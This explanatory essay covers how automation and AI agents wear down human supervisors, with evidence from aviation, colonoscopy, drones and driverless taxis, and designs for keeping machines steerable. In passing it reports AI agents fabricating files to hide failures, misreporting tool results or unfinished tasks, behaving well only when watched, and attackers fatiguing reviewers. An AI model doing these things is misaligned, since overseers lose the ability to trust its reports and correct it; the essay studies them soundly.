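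1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
2. The rest is mostly watching the machine and taking over in the rare cases it can't handle.
3. People lose skills they don't practise, and long spells of watching exhaust them.
4. So the operator faces the hardest cases with less practice than someone who did the whole job by hand.

Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training after a system is automated, although buyers tend to expect them to need less. Decades later, Strauch reviewed the influence of Bainbridge's paper and credited it with predicting problems that had since led to accidents.

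Endsley's automation conundrum, from 2017, is that this problem grows as the machine improves. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) states that the more reliable and robust the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what matters and be "able to take over manual control when needed". The dispatcher corrects two flights a day when the software mishandles 1 in 100. If the engineers reduced that to 1 in 10,000, she would correct one every 50 working days. She would then make five corrections in a year of 250 working days, as many as she used to make in two and a half days.

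In Endsley's figures for self-driving cars tested in California in 2017, Mercedes-Benz's cars averaged 4.5 miles between disengagements, the moments when a person takes over from the software, and Waymo's averaged 5,596. Someone who commutes 30 miles a day would take over from the first kind of car about seven times a day and from the second about twice a year, so the second driver has far less reason to watch the road. Most disengagements wouldn't have ended in a crash, but people drove about 490,000 miles per crash, and Endsley thought the cars still needed an alert driver.

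### Attention

Supervisors lose situation awareness and become slow to take over, which human factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. According to Endsley, this happens because people watch a machine less once they trust it, get less feedback than they did from the controls, and are more passive when watching than when doing the task themselves.

An experiment Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995 pointed to passivity as the main cause of lost situation awareness. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, until the system failed. Those with poorer situation awareness then took longer to make decisions. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

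In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on automation. As the software did more of the work, results in routine operation improved and, to a lesser extent, workload fell. But when the software failed, people who had relied on more automation did worse. This harm seemed most likely when software went from analysing information to choosing actions. More automation could therefore improve the delivery company's results on ordinary days but worsen them when the software fails. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the software fails, which laboratory experiments can't show because the experimenter decides when failures happen.

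How well people watch also depends on what they are watching for. In 1948 Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a light move around a circle of 100 lights and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. They often missed the jump. In 1963 Loeb and Binford had people listen for a hiss over 100 minutes. The listeners missed about 70% of the signals that were 0.6 decibels louder than the background noise, but only about 1% of those 2.1 decibels louder.

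The dispatcher will therefore probably notice a loud alarm even at the end of her shift. But software can sound an alarm only for a fault it has detected. The drone with the March map gives no warning, so its fault is more like Mackworth's light and easier to miss.

### Skill

Airline pilots get little practice at flying by hand. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has estimated that automation is in use for 90% of flight time, and some pilots who normally rely on it have made errors when they suddenly had to fly without it.

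The best-known recent numbers on lost skill come from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can point these out on the screen. The researchers compared examinations the doctors did without AI before the tool arrived with ones they did without it once they were using it regularly.

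HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, reports that the share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). According to The Hospitalist, there were 795 examinations before and 648 after, and the rate fell in every centre, though by very different amounts. At the old rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in about 145.

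The patients' age and sex don't explain the fall. The odds of finding an adenoma dropped to about 0.73 times their earlier value, and to 0.69 times after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, a slightly larger effect. Workload is a more serious alternative explanation. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Tired or hurried doctors might miss more adenomas without having lost any skill.

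The growths they missed may also have been mostly the less dangerous ones. Among patients with at least one adenoma, The Hospitalist reports an average of 0.22 advanced adenomas (the kind more likely to become cancer) before and 0.28 after. Multiplying these figures by the detection rates gives about 6 advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods. This is a rough calculation on small numbers, but it makes the fall in detection look less alarming.

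The lower detection rate may also reflect a loss of attention rather than skill, because the doctors may have got used to the software doing some of the looking and looked less carefully themselves. Researchers could test this by following them through a few weeks of unaided work. The doctors should recover faster if they had only become inattentive than if they had lost the skill. Patients as a whole may still have gained if the AI found more adenomas in the examinations that used it than the doctors missed in the unaided ones.

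### Time

The software on one of the drones warns the dispatcher 25 seconds before the drone would hit a wall. She needs 5 seconds to notice the warning, 20 to understand the problem and 10 to steer the drone away, a total of 35 seconds, which is 10 more than she has.

The first row of the table shows a dispatcher who was already following that drone. The last shows one who also hasn't flown by hand for a year. The figures are invented.

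| Dispatcher | Notice | Understand | Act | Total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following this drone, in practice | 1 s | 8 s | 10 s | 19 s | 6 s to spare |
| Watching 20 drones, in practice | 5 s | 20 s | 10 s | 35 s | 10 s late |
| Watching 20 drones, out of practice | 5 s | 20 s | 18 s | 43 s | 18 s late |

Lost attention and lost skill both slow the response in this example. Training the second dispatcher to steer twice as fast would still leave her 5 seconds late. A longer warning helps more, until several drones need her at once. If she notices all the warnings together and then deals with the drones one at a time, *n* drones take 5 + 30*n* seconds. With a 60-second warning, she could easily save one drone, but saving two would take 65 seconds.

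Engineers can't always provide a longer warning. University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* lists situations in which an automated car has to hand control back, and nobody can predict some of them a minute ahead, such as a car in front braking suddenly or an obstacle appearing on the road. Uber's software sounded its alarm only 0.2 seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg.

Understanding what is happening takes up the largest part of the dispatcher's time budget, and professionals find it hard even without time pressure. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which an aircraft's automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event. Such a wide range suggests that the pilots were not solely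 at fault. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) blames displays that give crews an incomplete idea of what the automation is doing, sometimes when it is working as designed.

### Eighteen flights that went wrong

In a 2025 re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, Rayo and colleagues studied how such surprises develop. For each event, they traced what the automated systems did, then how a mismatch developed between the crew's understanding, the machines' behaviour and the actual situation, and how it was corrected, if it was. Woods lists their findings in his slides.

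Some automated systems counteracted or overrode the pilots' efforts to save the aircraft. Some hid the fact that another system was malfunctioning, or compensated for it until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Safety systems sometimes missed failures they should have caught, which delayed the diagnosis, and sometimes raised false alerts that led the crew to do the wrong thing.

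Automation that compensates for a fault particularly reduces the time a supervisor has to intervene. A drone with a weak motor, for example, might stay level by running its other motors harder. The dispatcher sees a steady drone and gets no warning until those motors reach their limit. By then she has lost the minutes in which she could have landed it calmly.

Crews also couldn't always tell which functions they controlled and which the automation controlled. The automation changed its configuration without making that clear, and it could return control late and abruptly. It sometimes misbehaved in the busiest phases of a flight, when the crew had less time than they expected.

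Yet Rayo and colleagues also found that crews played a central part in resolving these situations. They reconfigured the automation, changing what the systems were doing and which were in charge. This takes a different skill from flying by hand, and a pilot can't do it without knowing how the systems affect one another.

Eighteen events chosen for investigation can't show how often automation causes or prevents trouble. They also leave out most of what crews do well, because a problem that a crew fixes promptly seldom becomes an accident. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, report that pilots regularly deal with failures in normal operations. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (FAA, 2023) describes accidents that would have been more severe if the crew hadn't intervened.

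### Does supervising AI agents wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe a user who has to pursue her own goal, approve the agent's actions, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its possible consequences. The agent produces plans, reasoning and messages to other programs faster than she can read them. She begins to approve actions out of habit, gets less practice at the underlying work, and becomes less able to spot actions she should refuse.

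Bainbridge had no reason to consider that developers would train and evaluate AI models partly on users' reactions. If a tired user approves any plan that reads smoothly, and the developer treats her approval as a sign of success, training will favour plans that read smoothly over plans that are sound. Although nobody intended it, the next model would then be harder to supervise.

The paper is a statement of position with no experiment of its own, and its evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others:

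| Step | Evidence about agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisors stop paying attention | Users' accounts of approval fatigue, interviews with developers | Decades of research on automation |
| They can't keep up with the agent | Long, fast and scattered records of its work, and some misleading reports | Studies of how people lose situation awareness |
| Their skills decay | Users' own accounts | Studies of chatbots and older automation |
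| Careless approval makes later agents worse | None yet | Users prefer chatbots that agree with them |

The second row is the most convincing because it depends on what agents do rather than on how people change over the years. Even an alert supervisor would struggle with the behaviour Mitchell and colleagues describe. They cite experiments in which agents hid a failure by fabricating files or using a different source from the one requested, and a finding that training models to reason better made them more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had returned.

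The third row matters most for the slogan, but the paper relies on other studies for its evidence there. One of them found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. But those people were writing, not supervising an agent, and weaker connections during a task don't necessarily mean that someone has lost an ability. To show that oversight itself erodes ability, researchers would have to test the same supervisors repeatedly over months, for instance by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the supervisors catch.

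The slogan also fails to distinguish doing a task from supervising it. The dispatcher loses her flying skills because she no longer flies, and she would lose them just as fast in any other job that didn't involve flying. Supervising might even make her a better supervisor. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, which doesn't suggest fading attention, although they may just let it run further before they check.

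Mitchell and colleagues expect the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works, and that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up. This difference makes adaptation harder but still possible. To settle whether people adapt, we would need to know how well experienced supervisors catch errors, which the OpenAI and Anthropic figures don't measure.

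### Are the pitfalls exaggerated?

Human factors researchers disagree about whether this account is too pessimistic. Hancock (2019), in *Some pitfalls in the promises of automated and autonomous vehicles*, called people "magnificently disqualified" for supervising an automated car. Joost de Winter, a driving researcher at Delft University of Technology, replied that his field, himself included, talks at length about the accidents automation causes and hardly mentions those it prevents.

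De Winter's best argument is that a driver who fails to see an obstacle ahead will hit it in an ordinary car, but in an automated car will crash only if the software fails at the same moment. He also cites a 2008 study in which military operators spotted targets along their route faster when the vehicle drove itself, since they had more attention to spare. Citing Loeb and Binford, he argues that people can keep watch perfectly well if the signal is clear. He thinks the lasting remedy is to improve sensors and software after each accident so that no other driver has the same one.

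The conundrum and de Winter's argument are compatible, because takeovers can get worse while accidents get rarer. The number of accidents is the number of software failures multiplied by the share that the supervisor doesn't catch:

| Software | Failures per 10,000 flights | Share she misses | Accidents per 10,000 flights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Four times as reliable | 25 | 60% | 15 |
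| A hundred times as reliable | 1 | 100% | 1 |

At worst, she misses every failure. So once the software is more than ten times as reliable as it was, the town is safer even if she is asleep, as long as each failure does no more damage than before. The danger comes before that point, when the software fails too rarely to hold her attention but still often enough to need it. These numbers are invented too, and nobody knows in general how quickly people stop catching errors as machines improve. But improving its software could make a company's flights more dangerous for a few years.

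Hancock had written that a small overall improvement would be little comfort to the families of people killed by automated cars. De Winter accepted that the public gives such deaths extra weight, and expected automated cars to become common only once they were considerably safer than human drivers. He worried that researchers who dwell on the pitfalls would delay their adoption while about 1.2 million people a year were dying on the roads.

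Hancock replied to de Winter and the other commentators that they agreed on most things and differed over specifics. He was more troubled by how to get anyone outside the field to listen. He sent the whole exchange to Elon Musk, whose complaints about press coverage of Tesla had prompted some of de Winter's remarks, but had no reply when the article went to print.

De Winter and Hancock later wrote a paper together, *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary* (2021), which discusses how people turn from controllers into monitors. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) lists loss of situation awareness and deskilling among the pitfalls of automation. So de Winter still believed in these pitfalls, and his complaint was about the balance.

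Aviation is the best long-run test because airliners became steadily more automated while their crews stayed on board. *Solving the Brittleness Problem* (Mohrmann, 2026) cites industry figures showing that accidents per million flights fell 60% by 2019, while the number of flights more than doubled. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 12 fatal airliner accidents in 2025, down from 15 in 2024. Deaths on board still rose from 268 to 420, because with so few accidents, one or two large ones determine the year's total.

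This record would be hard to explain if the pitfalls were as bad as the gloomiest accounts suggest, but it doesn't reflect automation alone. Airlines also got better engines, weather forecasts and training over those decades, and pilots went on rescuing aircraft from failures that never reached the accident statistics. Mohrmann also finds that the improvement is levelling off, and names the growing distance between crews and their increasingly complex aircraft as a key reason.

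## Dividing the work and keeping machines steerable

Even a supervisor who is alert, skilled and in no hurry can make results worse, because she will sometimes overrule a machine that was right. Suppose the delivery company's software and its dispatcher each look at the camera picture of a landing spot and decide whether it is safe. The software is right 90% of the time and the dispatcher 80%, and neither is more likely to err when the other does. Out of 100 landings, the company should expect this:

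| | Software right | Software wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Dispatcher right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Dispatcher wrong** | 18 | 2 |

They agree on 74 landings and are right about 72 of them. They disagree on the other 26, and the dispatcher has to choose. If she picks the right answer in a share *q* of these disagreements, the pair gets 72 + 26*q* landings right. That beats the software's 90 only if *q* is above 18/26, or about 69%.

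She could reach 69% by always deferring to the software, but then the company might not need her. Tossing a coin would give 50%, and always trusting her own answer would give 31%. To beat the software, she has to know something about when it goes wrong, for instance that it mistakes frozen ponds for car parks. If she judged every disagreement correctly, the pair would reach 98%.

As the software improves, she has to settle a larger share of their disagreements correctly to match its accuracy. If the software is right 99% of the time, she has to settle 96% of them correctly, and the most she can add is 0.8 percentage points. Shared mistakes also raise the share she needs. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and she also misjudges half of the landings that it gets wrong. She then needs 75%, and settling every disagreement correctly would bring the pair only to 95%. *The Past and Future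 of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that an AI may offer a person little independent information, in which case many real pairs would share mistakes like this.

A yes-or-no question also gives a team no room to come up with a better answer. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that with more than two possible answers, a team can settle on one that neither member had proposed.

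### What the experiments found

The best-known attempt to measure joint gain is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The effect sizes are expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

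Human-AI combinations beat people working alone by 0.64. But they did worse, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.39), than the better of the two working alone, which was usually the AI.

The average combines two opposite results. When the person was better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

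They illustrate this with a research team that used the same set-up for several tasks. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. If errors on the reviews were independent, that combined score implies that people settled about 60% of disagreements correctly. To beat the AI, they needed to settle more than about 69% correctly, which happens to be the same threshold as the dispatcher's.

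Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. An October update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and draws 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The margins of error overlap and nearly all the studies are different, so this shortfall isn't evidence that collaboration has got worse since 2024.

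Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, so most experimenters still don't check whether adding a person improves on it. For the update, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

Individual studies do find gains from combining people and AI. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with advice from a language model, which in turn had advice from a conventional optimisation program. They scored about 10% higher than either the model without a person or a person with only the program, whichever did better. The gain was largely consistent across participants, but the experiment used only three patterns of demand, so the gain may not carry over to other businesses.

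Average scores on set tasks also measure only part of a supervisor's value. If the dispatcher's involvement means two fewer successful landings in every 100, but once in five years she stops a faulty update from bringing drones down on a motorway, she may well be worth keeping. The meta-analyses can't measure this benefit because few experiments include rare disasters.

### Splitting the task

In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Vaccaro and colleagues think this was often a poor arrangement, and that the person and the AI should each do the part of the work they do better.

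The landings show how much this could matter. Suppose 75 of every 100 are in ordinary places and 25 are in gardens:

| | Software right | Dispatcher right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 ordinary landings | 72 | 57 |
| 25 garden landings | 18 | 23 |
| All 100 | 90 | 80 |

If the software judges the ordinary landings and the dispatcher judges the gardens, they get 72 + 23 = 95 right. She looks at 25 pictures instead of 100 and never has to settle a disagreement. Some sorting mistakes would make little difference to the total. If the software failed to recognise ten of the gardens and judged them itself, the total would drop only to 93.

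The evidence for dividing work between people and machines is encouraging but thin. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance. Those three showed an average joint gain of 0.22, with a margin of error so wide that the true effect could easily be a loss. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results compared with both people alone and the better of person or machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis to test, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

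A division of work can be fixed beforehand or change during the work. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) explains the difference using the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity. Two flatmates could clean their living room by agreeing that one vacuums before work and the other mops in the evening. Bratman calls this "prepackaged cooperation" and doesn't count it as full collaboration. In full collaboration, one flatmate starts filling the bucket when he sees the vacuuming is nearly done, or lifts the sofa so the other can clean under it.

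Fixed allocation is easier to learn and test, but it keeps sending ordinary landings to the software even when fog makes them difficult, and it leaves the dispatcher without practice at those landings. Flexible allocation would let her take them over in fog and hand them back when it clears, but someone has to notice the change and both sides have to know who is in charge. In the eighteen aviation events that Rayo and colleagues re-analysed, crews often didn't know who was in charge.

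Teams can settle most of this in advance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists questions for research teams that apply equally well to the delivery company, including who has shown more competence at each task, who has information the other lacks, and when the team should accept an AI's recommendation automatically.

### Seeing, predicting and redirecting the machine

Whether a person or a machine does a task, the other may need to step in. Researchers on human-robot teamwork, including Bradshaw, ask for three properties that make this possible. Observability means a person can see what the machine is doing and what state it is in, predictability means they can tell what it will do next, and directability means they can change what it does.

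A drone that is compensating for a weak motor is easier to observe if the screen shows how hard each motor is working, rather than just that the drone is level. The drone is more predictable if it displays its next two minutes of flight as a line on the map. It is directable if the dispatcher can tell it to keep away from the canal without flying it herself.

These properties save time. The dispatcher who was watching 20 drones was 10 seconds too late to stop one from hitting a wall. If a better display had let her understand the problem in 5 seconds instead of 20, she would have had 5 seconds to spare. A button that makes the drone hover would help even more. If she notices the warning after 5 seconds, as before, and presses the button 2 seconds later, the drone is safe and she can work out the problem afterwards. A button like this only works for machines that can wait safely. An airliner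 can't hover, and an AI agent halfway through moving a company's customer records may do more damage by stopping than by finishing.

A highly automated machine can still be easy to direct. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that levels of automation lead designers to think they must give up human control to get more automation. He treats the two as separate dimensions and wants most designs to be high on both. For example, a modern camera sets its own focus and exposure, while the photographer still decides what to photograph.

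The control software in Boeing's 737 MAX was deficient in all three respects. It relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed it couldn't fail, so they left it out of the pilots' manual, and pilots weren't trained to override it. Pilots could hardly observe or predict a system they didn't know about, and few would have known how to redirect it.

Engineers can look for such faults before they build anything. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) list every point where a person and a machine exchange information and ask how each exchange could fail. They try this on an imaginary AI that suggests to air traffic controllers the order in which planes should land. The suggested order might keep changing, or take too long to understand during an emergency. A controller who repeatedly can't make sense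 of the suggestions may start to ignore them, or follow them without understanding. The method helps engineers find questions to ask, but its inventors haven't shown that it prevents accidents.

Much of the work on directability for AI agents is about how to stop them. Singapore's government advises running the off switch for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with. Some developers also want milder measures, such as slowing an agent down or cutting its access to sensitive data, and a way to undo what it has done. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read.

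More information on the screen isn't always better. The dispatcher could study the motor loads of one drone, but with 20 four-motor drones she would have 80 figures to watch.

### Explanations and confidence displays

A machine can also report its confidence to its supervisor, which is useful only if that confidence is lower when the machine is wrong. Suppose the landing software marks its answer "unsure" in 80% of the cases it gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right, and the dispatcher overrules it only when they disagree and it is unsure. The pair then settles 22.6 of the 26 disagreements correctly on average, and is right 94.6% of the time overall. If the software marked right and wrong answers "unsure" at the same rate, the same rule would give 88.3%, which is worse than never overruling the software.

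*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants worked with AI systems that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a system was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one. When that probability was 0.1 higher, the advantage of the person and AI together over the better of the two alone was about 2 percentage points greater. So a developer who can't make a system more accurate could still make it a better partner by improving how well its confidence tracks whether it is correct.

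The evidence for explanations is weaker. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of confidence made a significant difference on average, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to both. In the 2026 update, the improvement over people working alone was larger when the AI gave explanations. Newer systems may give better explanations, but this finding was also exploratory.

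The results on confidence are easier to reconcile because the 2024 average included both informative and uninformative displays, and *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that the difference between them matters.

Both aids can mislead. A confidence display makes a confident mistake more persuasive, and Anthropic's researchers have found that the reasoning a language model writes out doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so a supervisor may check reasoning that is plausible but wasn't the basis for the answer. An explanation is safer if it points to something she can verify. If the software only reports "The lawn is clear", she has to trust it, but if it draws a box around the lawn it judged empty, she can see that it missed the paddling pool.

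### Friction where mistakes are costly

Designers usually try to make approval quick, but deliberate friction slows it at the few steps where a mistake would be serious, for instance by requiring a second look, a written reason or a short delay. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, had three increasingly strict levels of friction. It asked the user to confirm actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some risky tasks outright.

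The argument is about where to direct limited attention. If the dispatcher gives each of 200 flights a minute, she spends more than three hours a day reviewing them and is probably approving them without looking by the end. If she gives four minutes to each of the five flights that land near a school and lets the others go without review, she spends 20 minutes. Singapore's guidance on agents similarly recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, or that cross a boundary the user has set.

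Friction can protect against people as well as machines. Shneiderman's examples include a car that won't start until the driver passes a breath test, and rail systems that stop train drivers from taking curves too fast.

There is little direct evidence that friction helps people supervise agents. The closest finding is that people rely less on a machine if they have to give their own answer first. Designers should avoid adding friction to refusals, since extra work discourages people from correcting an AI.

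Too many stops bring back approval fatigue. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers down with requests or giving them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. Friction also works only if someone knows which steps matter, and some harm builds up through steps that are each trivial.

### Authority that grows with the record

Machines could also need approval less often as they prove reliable. Participants in an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 recommended that developers use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, rather than grant autonomy by default. Experienced users of Claude Code already relax their approvals, but they rely on their own impressions.

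The company has to choose its test carefully. Suppose it lets the software launch drones by itself after 300 flawless flights in a row. Software that mishandles 1 flight in 100 has only a 5% chance of getting through any particular 300. But if the count restarts after each mistake, the same software will need about 1,900 flights on average to produce such a run, which takes less than ten days at 200 flights a day. The company can avoid this by running a fixed trial, where it decides beforehand which flights will count.

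The company also needs a rule for taking authority back, for instance after a major software update or when the November storms begin. This is harder in practice than granting authority, because by then the company may have fewer dispatchers and more customers.

A good track record is least informative when a machine behaves well because someone is watching. Such a machine would pass every trial and gain more authority each time. The Singapore recommendations on agents cover malfunction, misuse and attack, but not agents that work exactly as engineered and still pursue the wrong goals.

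### Limits set before the machine acts

Some agents take too many small actions for a person to approve each one, and do harm that is visible only when the actions are considered together. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a professor whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent declines meetings for good reasons, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to them. The professor considers supervising students one of her main duties and would never have chosen this outcome, though no single refusal would have looked wrong to her.

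If she approved each message, she would have no use for the agent. Their alternative is anticipatory oversight, in which she sets the terms before the agent starts. Those terms have four kinds of content, and for this agent they might look like this:

- Purposes: keep the correspondence moving, and put students before journalists when both want the same hour.
- Boundaries: never send an unpublished manuscript outside the group.
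- Considerations: supervising students matters even when it is inconvenient.
- Escalation triggers: ask her before refusing more than a third of students' requests in any week.

The terms need enforcement. Training can make the agent responsive to them, but Baum and colleagues also want restrictions that don't depend on the agent's disposition. The program could block certain attachments, or an outside monitor could count the refusals and alert the professor. Afterwards she reads what the agent did and revises the terms.

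This can fail if she writes poor terms, the system doesn't turn them into something the agent can follow, the agent doesn't comply, or she doesn't read the logs. Compliance is already a problem. Baum and colleagues cite a test of working agents in which some reported unfinished tasks as finished. They also admit that tidy documents and regular reviews can create an illusion of control. If an agent meant for high-risk use can't meet their conditions, they think its owner should wait before deploying it.

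The paper is a philosophical argument, and nobody has yet compared such agents with ordinary ones in a trial. The professor can easily write the trigger about students after a bad week, but would struggle to think of it beforehand. Revising the terms after each round therefore works better for a secretary, whose early mistakes mostly do little harm, than for a weapon or a power station, where the first mistake may be serious.

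The professor's terms serve the professor, but Hancock calls for "human-centred and human favouring constraints" on autonomous machines in general in *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017). He asks the people who design and introduce these machines to put users' needs above technical and financial goals. Such a limit might require the delivery company to leave some flights to people so that they keep their skills, even if the software would do slightly better.

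Hancock argued that autonomous systems have less and less contact with any human controller, and that nothing in the technical or commercial pressures behind them will reverse that. Limits that are good for people will therefore appear only if somebody imposes them. He wasn't hopeful that society would do so, and a company that adopts them on its own bears the full cost. The limits could also lead to deaths if they keep people in jobs that machines do more safely.

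### The case for removing the human fallback

Most of the designs so far keep a person available to correct the machine. For some tasks, it may be better to confine the machine to conditions it can handle without human correction.

The case against relying on a human supervisor draws on the ways supervision fails. A driver who seldom has to take over does it badly, and her presence also lets engineers leave the hardest moments to her, as Uber's engineers did in Tempe. Without an operator, they would have had to make the car brake for Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian it killed, or keep it off the road.

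A company that removes the driver has to decide where and when the car may run (its operational design domain), and the car has to be able to stop safely by itself. Shneiderman, who generally wants people in control, accepts full computer control for airbags, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes because nobody could intervene in time. For these systems, he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring.

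The best evidence for this design comes from driverless taxis. The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove with nobody behind the wheel. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

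Waymo staff wrote that study, but other evidence is consistent with its findings. Streetsblog (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for the general driving population, and 90% fewer than for recent car models with modern driver assistance.

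Waymo's newer figures, which the company compiled itself, are stronger still. EVwire reports that over 220 million miles to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. That is 45 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 actual crashes against 48 expected. Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million miles by June. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so even this distance is too short to show much about deaths.

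People still help Waymo's cars. No human drives them, either on board or remotely, according to an earlier study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. But when a car meets a confusing scene, it can send remote staff a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and they can suggest a route. The car keeps driving itself and doesn't have to follow their advice. Other staff fetch cars that get stuck.

This job is much easier than the one Uber gave its operator, because a car can slow down or stop while it waits for an answer. It can still go wrong if many requests arrive at once. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights across San Francisco, Waymo's cars sent so many confirmation requests that some answers came late, and stationary taxis added to the congestion. Waymo's remote staff had the same trouble as the dispatcher in a storm, though the result was mostly traffic jams.

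The design depends on knowing the limits of the machine's competence. Larwood and colleagues suggest that a system could warn people when it nears the edge of its domain, but note that the edge may be hard to detect and that validating a domain is an unsolved research problem. A safety record from one city may also not hold in another. According to Streetsblog, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, though differences in police reporting may explain part of that gap.

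A driverless taxi's operating conditions are also much easier to limit than an AI agent's. Waymo can map its streets and suspend the service in bad weather. An agent with access to a company's files and the open internet meets situations that no one has anticipated, and it may have no equivalent of pulling over. The crash data are strong evidence against keeping a human driver as the fallback for narrow, frequent tasks with a safe way to stop, but they provide little evidence about jobs whose limits nobody can state.

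People also keep authority over a machine confined to certain conditions, because they set those conditions before it acts. Waymo's managers choose the cities and the weather limits, and they decide when to suspend the service.

The designs guard against different failures, and most of them can be combined:

| Design | Failure it addresses | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed split of tasks | The weaker judge overrules the stronger | Knowing beforehand which cases suit whom |
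| Flexible split of tasks | Conditions change, or one side has too much to do | Handovers that both sides notice |
| Observability, predictability and directability | The supervisor can't understand or redirect the machine in time | Uncluttered displays and a safe state to wait in |
| Explanations and confidence displays | She trusts right and wrong answers equally | Confidence that falls when the machine is wrong |
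| Friction at consequential steps | She approves serious actions out of habit | Few stops, at the right steps |
| Authority that grows with reliability | The machine gets more freedom than its record supports | A fair trial, and a willingness to take authority back |
| Anticipatory oversight | Harm builds up through many acceptable actions | Good terms, enforcement and someone who reads the logs |
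| Hancock's human-favouring limits | Technical and financial goals override people's needs | Someone with the power to impose them |
| Confinement without a human fallback | The person who should take over can't do so in time | Detecting the edge of the machine's competence |

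## Competition, responsibility and law

A company that limits its machines for people's sake bears the whole cost if its rivals don't do the same. Suppose the delivery company has one rival in town, and each must decide whether to keep a person reviewing flights. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with the delivery company's first.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
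| --- | --- | --- |
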